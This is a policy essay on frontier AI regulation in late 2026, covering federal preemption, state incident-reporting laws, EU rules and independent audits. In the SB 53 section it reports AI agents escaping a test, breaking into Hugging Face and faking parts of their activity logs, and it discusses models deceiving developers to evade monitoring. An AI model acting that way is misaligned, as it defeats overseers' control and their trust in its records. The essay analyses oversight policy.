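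One problem with the wording is that SB 53 is already in force, so a court might question whether its obligations are "new", although the sponsors clearly want to displace them. A larger problem is that the bill's own duties apply only above its computation threshold, while section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a company lost control of a model trained just below the threshold, the federal bill wouldn't require a report, and section 9 would probably stop a state from requiring one.

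A state's rules could also lapse before the federal ones are ready. Section 9 contains no waiting period, but the bill gives the under secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

| Proposal | State rules it would block | For how long | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz moratorium, 2025 | Most state AI regulation | 10 years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
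| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Rules specifically on how companies develop models | 3 years | Sponsors split it into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No end date in section 9 | In committee |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Only rules less protective than the federal law | Not yet known | Outline published, full text not released |

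The bill covers fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption has no expiry date. At a debate on 1 December, Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies with more force to a permanent freeze.

Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, now wants it to set a federal minimum standard. Her outline of 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Lau and colleagues add that she may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January must start again in the next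 one.

A federal floor is easy to apply when two rules differ only in strictness. If federal law gives a company 15 days to report an incident and a state gives it one day, the state's rule is more protective. But if a state requires a different kind of audit, with its own tests and list of approved auditors, someone has to decide whether that adds protection or only work. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, suggested at the same debate that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. That would give states less reason to add rules and companies less reason to fear them, but getting Trump to sign such a law would be much harder.

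### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The technology industry's main argument for preempting state AI laws is that companies can't sensibly follow fifty different laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

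The figure also covers state AI laws in general, including rules on hiring software and chatbots, so it is weak evidence about frontier safety. Only three states have enacted the kind of law that the FRONTIER Act targets. Utah's failed bill used the same computation and revenue thresholds as California's law. A developer that already writes a safety framework for California could probably reuse most of it elsewhere.

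Matt Schruers, the association's president, gave a better example of a real conflict at the December debate. Some online safety laws require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect to do so. States could create a similar conflict for frontier models if they adopted incompatible audit requirements or definitions. That is a good reason for Congress to set common definitions and a single reporting form, but it could do both without limiting how much safety a state may demand.

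### Competition with China

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the FRONTIER Act, warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Others cite the same worry to oppose binding rules altogether. They argue that rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, leaving the most powerful systems with a rival government that may be less careful with them.

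The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A long approval process before every release could delay a developer by months, while publishing a safety framework or reporting a break-in takes staff time but needn't delay training. Some safety rules would help America stay ahead. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A foreign agency that stole them would get the model without paying to train it.

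The government also seems willing to give up some advantages over China. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. That many chips would probably help China catch up more than incident reports from American companies would.

The objection is harder to answer for rules that do slow development. A unilateral pause could make things worse if the main danger is an unfriendly government with better AI. But being first doesn't protect anyone from a model that its own developer can't control. People who disagree about regulation often disagree about which of these dangers is greater, and estimates of compliance costs can't settle that question.

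### Fear of presidential abuse

An official with the power to stop dangerous models could also use it against a company that has annoyed the president. The FRONTIER Act would give this power to the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president appoints. Democrats who support the bill would be giving the power to an administration they distrust, and Republicans would be giving it to whoever wins the presidency in 2028.

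Presidents can already put pressure on technology companies without any such law. In November, Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive soon after he resigned, and it did. The bill tries to limit informal pressure as well as create a formal power. It makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue over any other attempt. But this protection covers only actions based substantially on that risk. A president who wanted to punish a developer could cite another reason, such as government contracts.

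### Company money and company proposals

AI companies and investors have spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light national rules over state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Butler, who opposes preemption, puts the industry's total contributions to political committees in 2025 at hundreds of millions of dollars, though he mentions the figure only in passing. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

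Campaign money may have its greatest effect on bills that never get a vote, because a legislator who fears a well-funded opponent can avoid the subject. That influence doesn't show up in vote counts. The industry has a mixed record in the fights that were decided. It got the veto it wanted in California in 2024, then lost the fight over the moratorium, and in 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite the trade association's request for a veto.

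Developers also say they want regulation. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Anthropic has drafted legislation for discussion. This support makes it harder for opponents to claim that any binding rule would ruin the industry.

OpenAI's position has changed, however. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later, under a different administration, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI has been more consistent in preferring federal rules to state ones. When it opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it argued that the federal government should make these rules instead of the states, and its latest proposal is also for national rules. It may sincerely want a federal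 law and also want to avoid regulation by individual states.

### Do developers want rules to keep out rivals?

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission has described the leading developers' calls for regulation as "moat digging". In business, a moat is whatever stops competitors from taking a company's profits.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they organise to get it, while millions of customers each lose a little and barely notice. One of the most valuable benefits is control over who may enter the market. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating American airlines hadn't allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938.

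Safety rules can have a similar effect without anyone refusing an application, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small company as for a large one. If audits and paperwork cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $50 million.

The tiers in the FRONTIER Act address much of this concern. A start-up with little revenue stays in the lowest tier, which is exempt from the audits, and only the highest tier faces continuous outside assessment. A challenger that has just reached the middle tier would have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so our hypothetical $10 million would add about 3% to its yearly spending, a burden that would hardly keep it out of the market. A licence that officials could refuse would be much closer to what Stigler had in mind.

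OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which applied only to very expensive models. Their opposition also doesn't fit the simple version of the theory very well. If strict safety law were mainly a way to crush small rivals, these companies should have welcomed the bill.

Stigler's theory fits preemption better, because a large developer can gain more from a mild national law that blocks stricter state laws than from any barrier to start-ups. Capture of this kind would produce rules that look like safety regulation but require little beyond what the companies already do. The FRONTIER Act as introduced isn't an obvious case, since its audit requirements go further than California's law. But the possibility of capture is a good reason to look closely at which state laws a company wants removed when it asks for a federal one.

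A rule can still be good when companies support it out of self-interest. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they were good for business. A developer might likewise support audits because they hurt a careless rival, and the audits could still prevent accidents. Companies' responses to Trahan's revision could show which part of a national law they care about. A developer that supports the revision's duties even with stronger state laws left in place is giving up the benefit that critics suspect it wants most.

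## Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents

Legislators have made the most progress with a fairly mild form of regulation, requiring developers to disclose what they do about safety. California's law has applied since January 2026. Both it and New York's law require developers to publish their safety plans, follow them, and report serious safety incidents to the government, but neither sets a standard for how safe a model must be.

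### One model under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes an important change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

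A company's staff may use the model internally before its release. The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the company writes to the office with another reasonable schedule. They are confidential, and only office staff with a specific need may read them.

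The company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Large developers already publish a "system card", a long technical document about each new model, and the law lets them use it instead of a separate report. The company may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain what kind of information it removed and keep the original for five years.

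The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the state needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public can't obtain the report through a records request, but from January 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that doesn't name companies.

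The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general or a federal authority. Officials may have no other way to learn about something a company has decided not to report.

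### How the definition of an incident shrank

The reporting duties all depend on the definition of a critical safety incident, which the legislature narrowed considerably in the last months before SB 53 passed. The earlier wording appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing.

| Type of event | July 2025 draft | Final law |
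|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights without permission | Always an incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Threshold of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
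| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Always, except in a test designed to provoke the behaviour | The same exception, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The casualty threshold became stricter for companies, but the other three changes favoured them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in a second analysis, in September, that the legislature had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns.

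If a foreign spy copied the weights of a company's most dangerous model but nobody had been hurt yet, the theft wouldn't count as an incident under the category written for stolen weights. The 24-hour rule may not require a report either, because it applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident. The company could therefore argue that it had nothing to report, even if the thief was preparing to use the model for a biological attack. Under the July draft, the theft alone would have counted as an incident.

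Both versions of the bill sensibly exempted tests in which researchers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them, because an emergency office would learn little from a report on every such test. Since the exemption was in both, it doesn't explain why the final law requires no report until someone is injured. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, object that if companies report only mass casualties or enormous losses, governments will learn little they wouldn't have heard anyway.

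### The Hugging Face attack under the final text

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under the statute.

Most of the definition clearly doesn't apply. The agents didn't steal model weights in a way that hurt anyone, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody died or was injured. The July draft would probably have covered the attack, because it counted a loss of control that damaged property.

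Deception is harder to rule out. It counts only if the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, but METR later found that they had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. This looks like deception in the ordinary sense, though OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to pass a test, not to mislead the company.

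The law also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet, since an attack with limited financial losses and no injuries is much less severe than the disasters the law describes. But the condition concerns the risk the behaviour demonstrates, which may be much greater than the harm it caused. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this attack involved both. KQED reports that it included more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. A prosecutor could argue that agents capable of this could do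 far more damage to a power grid. OpenAI could reply that everyone already knew its models could hack, so the attack showed no increase in risk.

California's officials took the narrow view. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. METR had not yet published its findings about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office later said the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The state could still change its position, because Attorney General Rob Bonta, who alone can sue under the disclosure rules, has announced an investigation of the attack.

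People can argue about this for months, which is a problem because a company has 15 days to report. It may need a long investigation to decide whether a model was deceptive and what that implies about catastrophic risk. As Arnold and Llerena point out, incident reports are supposed to help answer such questions. If Snow's reading stands, California's first yearly summary could leave out the largest AI break-in of 2026.

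The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models didn't trigger the law either. OpenAI now wants California to go beyond reporting requirements, according to Fortune (2026).

A better trigger might be a model entering someone else's computer system without permission. A company could usually apply that test within a day of discovering the incident, and it would cover the incidents at Hugging Face, the Medicare portal and the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into. It would also cover some trivial cases, so the first report should be short. Arnold and Llerena suggest more relaxed deadlines for events that don't need an emergency response. They would also let agencies demand details later, such as how the company detected the breach and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. SB 53's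 short form requires neither detail, so it wouldn't have revealed the warnings that OpenAI missed in May and June.

### New York's faster deadline

New York adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident but gave companies much less time to report one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text of the act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives a developer 72 hours to report after it determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The act keeps California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

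When New York's deadline starts may matter as much as how short it is. A company in California could claim that it hadn't "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating, which would be harder to argue in New York. OpenAI waited 29 days after logging the Medicare breach to tell Australia, because it wanted more facts. Neither state's deadline would have applied, as the breach almost certainly wasn't a critical safety incident. Nobody was injured, and the data was of limited value. New York's rule wouldn't allow that delay for an incident that did qualify.

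New York also gives the job to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which large developers will pay for. The office can write regulations and require further information after an incident. Companies must submit summaries of internal risk every three months unless the office agrees to a different schedule. It may share those summaries with other government bodies. California's law expressly lets officials pass on incident reports and employees' reports, but it doesn't mention the internal summaries. The summaries could contain the earliest warning of a dangerous model, so it seems unwise to leave them with an emergency office that may not have anyone qualified to assess them.

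If Congress acts, companies may not have to file everything twice. Each state's office may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least roughly as strict as its own, although companies would still have to send New York a copy of each report.

### Europe's wider triggers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act and show in some other way that they do.

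The Code gives a company two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A reasonable suspicion that its model was responsible is enough to require a report. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

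| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone be hurt? | Yes, or the damage must be catastrophic, except in some cases of deception | Same as California | No. Serious cybersecurity breaches count |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
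| What the public learns about incidents | Yearly summary without company names | Yearly summary without company names, from 2028 | No automatic publication |

The Code names stolen model weights and cyberattacks as examples of serious cybersecurity breaches, so it would cover our foreign spy. It also seems to cover the Hugging Face attack, in which case OpenAI would have had until about 25 July to report it. But the act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved, so it could argue that the duties didn't apply to that model. The argument is weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to customers that summer.

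Europe and California also differ in what officials and the public can see. A company that signs the Code gives the AI Office its full safety framework and a detailed report on each model, with very few redactions. It has to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks. In California, anyone can read the framework and the transparency report, but the state doesn't automatically get the parts the company redacts. California therefore relies much more on outsiders to notice when a company breaks its commitments.

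### Holding a company to its own framework

Under SB 53, California can seek a civil penalty against a company that ignores its own safety framework. Previously, the company risked little more than embarrassment. The company chooses its tests and the law requires it to carry them out, so the legislature doesn't need to know which tests work best for a new kind of model.

An accusation against OpenAI shows how this might work. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing every new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI would place the model in one of three risk tiers for each danger and take the precautions listed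 for that tier.

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compared this framework with the system cards for OpenAI's releases since May. It found no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, and alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies can choose their rules but "have to follow through".

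OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It said it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy it calls the foundation of its safety work, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It added that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements.

This is a reasonable defence on cyberattacks, where OpenAI may have done the promised work under another name. It is much less convincing on loss of control. The older policy doesn't include an assessment of that danger, according to the Midas Project, and OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test and attacked another company.

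Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI skipped the loss-of-control assessment or did it and left the result out of the system cards. If it skipped a promised assessment, it violated its own framework, and if it left out the result, its transparency reports probably lacked a summary that the law requires. The attorney general could find out which happened, but the Midas Project can't sue.

OpenAI had faced a similar allegation in February, over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was about when the Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards. OpenAI said they were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A company that writes its own rules can leave them vague and later choose the interpretation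 that suits it.

### Promising less

A company can also avoid breaking promises by promising less. Suppose one developer says it will run five named tests and withhold any model that fails one, while a rival says only that it will "consider relevant evidence" before release. If both release equally dangerous models that failed all five tests, only the first has clearly broken its framework, so the law punishes the company that made the more useful promise.

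SB 53 requires companies to address ten subjects, but they can say very little about each. The July 2025 draft required them to describe their plans in "specific detail", while the final law requires them only to describe how they "approach" each subject. New York's version is a little stronger because it requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle each one.

Companies can also withdraw a promise. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge to pause. The law allows such changes if the company publishes and justifies them, and no official has to accept the justification. Because the company has 30 days to publish, it could apparently weaken a rule, release a model under the weaker version and tell the public afterwards.

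The internal-risk summaries have a similar weakness. The company must summarise any assessment it makes, but the law doesn't set a minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of rule gives a company a reason to do fewer assessments, or less thorough ones.

Publicity limits how weak a company can make its framework, since customers, employees and journalists can compare it with those of its rivals. A regulator can do more by deciding what a framework must contain. The EU's Code requires signatories to assess the same four dangers that appear in OpenAI's framework. If OpenAI included one of them, loss of control, to comply with the Code, then the promise that the Midas Project now wants California to enforce came from a European requirement.

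Someone still has to check whether companies do what they promise. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

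## Independent audits and licensed verifiers

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a company did what its own safety framework or the law requires. For example, an auditor who could read OpenAI's internal files could find out fairly quickly whether the company did the loss-of-control assessment it had promised. Passing a compliance audit is weak evidence of safety if the company's framework promises little.

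In an adequacy assessment, an outsider judges whether the plan itself is good enough. METR (2026) made such a judgement in May when it reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, which dealt with the danger of AI automating AI research. It found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model, but METR thought the survey offered little evidence about the overall risk, in part because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic could have followed all of its own procedures and still received the same assessment.

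Auditors can use company records to check whether a developer ran a safety test. Whether the tests were adequate matters more but is much harder to judge, because experts still disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe enough.

### State laws in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report, and send both to the state's emergency management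 agency and attorney general. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden says it covers the company's compliance with the act and its internal controls for complying. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* mentions only the act's requirements for safety frameworks, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the audit examines "model risks and mitigations", which sounds closer to an assessment of whether the mitigations are adequate. Greenberg Traurig's summary matches Skadden's, so this is probably a compliance audit. An auditor would have to report that a developer had skipped a promised test, but probably wouldn't have to report that the test was useless.

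California chose a voluntary system. On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The same day he signed SB 813, which lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an auditor with proven expertise in AI risk as an independent verification organisation (IVO) (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending an IVO that has conflicts of interest or misrepresents its findings.

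No company has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). A company that does can pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues the company over harm caused by its model, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case, so the company gets a fairly small legal benefit for opening its files to outsiders.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

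The FRONTIER Act would require every large frontier developer to have a yearly compliance audit, starting a year after the bill became law. Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO to assess continuously whether their precautions were adequate. The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security would license IVOs after examining their methods, staff qualifications and independence from the AI industry.

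| | Who must have it | What the outsider judges | How often | Who chooses the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with the act | Yearly, from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Risks of an AI system or model | No set schedule | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act audit | Large and very large frontier developers | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Yearly | The developer |
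| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Very large frontier developers | Whether precautions are adequate | Continuously, with a report at least every six months | The developer, from licensed IVOs |

According to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, an IVO could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including for models the company used only internally. The company could impose narrow security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access in its report.

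Suppose an IVO found that a developer's monitoring missed agents that hid their activity. It would send its report to the company and the under secretary at the same time, so officials wouldn't have to rely on the company's account of the findings. The company would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the IVO would then have a week to give a signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate. The company would also have to publish a redacted copy of the original report within 30 days. If the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could consider an emergency order.

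Outside an emergency, the company's duty to fix a problem is less clear. The bill would fine it for failing to respond to the IVO but doesn't expressly require it to carry out the recommendations. The under secretary's regulations might settle this, since they must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

Under the bill's adequacy standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each. A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. If the chance were one in 100, the expected loss would be $100 billion and the model would fail. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities precisely enough to distinguish these cases with much confidence, so two competent IVOs could reach opposite verdicts.

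The standard can also excuse carelessness. If a $10 million precaution would halve the risk in the first case, it would prevent $5 billion in expected losses. But the model already passes without it, so the IVO would have no clear basis for calling the precaution necessary. A better standard would also require precautions that cost much less than the harm they prevent.

Companies that are already very large would have to hire an IVO starting one year after the under secretary licensed the first IVO with capacity for a client. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, so assessments might start about 18 months after the bill passed. Assessments would not start at all if no organisation qualified for a licence.

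### Why use private verifiers?

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark set out the theory behind this kind of scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise to write detailed rules for AI and can't revise them fast enough. They propose that a government instead decide what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for customers, so each would have a reason to find cheaper and better ways to make AI safe, and the government would only have to check their results.

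Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A developer that met a private body's standards would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. An early version of SB 813 included a similar arrangement, but the legislature removed it.

One objection is that developers will hire whichever verifier is easiest to satisfy. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they were selling, and could take their business elsewhere if they didn't like a grade. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed.

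Hadfield and Clark would have the government revoke the licence of a private regulator that got bad results. That could work for self-driving cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare one regulator's customers with another's. Catastrophes are much rarer, so a careful regulator and a lazy one might both go ten years without one, and the lazy one would probably have more customers by then.

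The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate precautions, even if no disaster had occurred. Revocation wouldn't be required if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The under secretary would need staff who could judge for themselves whether precautions were adequate, so using private verifiers would save the government some work but wouldn't remove its need for experts.

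The bill would also make IVOs immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. The only exception would be for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might take on work in which a single mistake could bankrupt them. But with this much protection, a lenient IVO would have little to fear apart from losing its licence.

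### An experiment on who pays the auditor

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe an experiment that tested whether hiring auditors differently would make them more honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose the customer.

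The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half the factories under new rules for two years, while the others kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned each factory an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a common pool. Engineers from independent institutions revisited a random sample of these factories soon after the audits and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors were also paid more for more accurate readings.

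The researchers also had independent teams measure pollution at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as if the auditors had chosen a number that would pass.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a pollution standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully at the factories where the new rules applied. This is strong evidence that the terms of the work had corrupted the audits, and that the state could get better audits without finding more honest auditors.

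Average pollution at the factories under the new rules also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, mostly because the worst polluters cut their emissions. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down. The reduction is modest, but the regulator had changed only the audits, not the pollution limits. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

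The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. But it does reveal a weakness in the AI laws. The FRONTIER Act and SB 813 forbid fees that depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes this year's report can still hire someone else next year. This can influence the auditor even if the developer never offers a bribe or complains.

A state could instead assign the auditors itself and charge developers for the audits, much as New York will charge them for its AI office. The federal bill would also let the under secretary order another assessment to check an earlier one, similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. These checks would be more convincing if a different organisation did them at times the companies couldn't predict.

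This would probably work better for compliance audits than for adequacy assessments. Someone can recheck whether a company ran a test, just as an engineer can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but no instrument can measure whether a model's precautions are adequate. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors, and few organisations currently have the skills to assess a frontier model.

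### How nuclear companies inspect each other

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund, to inspect their plants. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks watching how each plant operates. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but it shares them with the industry's chief executives at their annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considers them when it sets premiums.

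In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the scholar Joseph Rees explained why competitors would accept this. The public and the government tend to judge nuclear power as a whole, so a serious accident at one company's plant could close everyone else's. Each company therefore has a financial reason to care whether the others are safe.

INPO still needed a strong regulator behind it. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting enough improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the top executives left.

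Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but government regulation also became stricter in those years.

AGI developers share a reputation to some extent. OpenAI's breach led Anthropic to look for similar accidents, and Australia's planned regulator would cover every frontier company. But most nuclear companies had their own regional markets when they founded INPO, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers. If OpenAI has a bad accident, some of its customers may move to Anthropic. AI companies would also be reluctant to let a rival's engineers watch them train a model.

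The American chemical industry shows what can happen when companies share a reputation but nobody enforces the rules. It launched a programme called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where a gas leak killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members had reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time, members faced no outside inspections or explicit penalties.

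### Evaluators inside the companies

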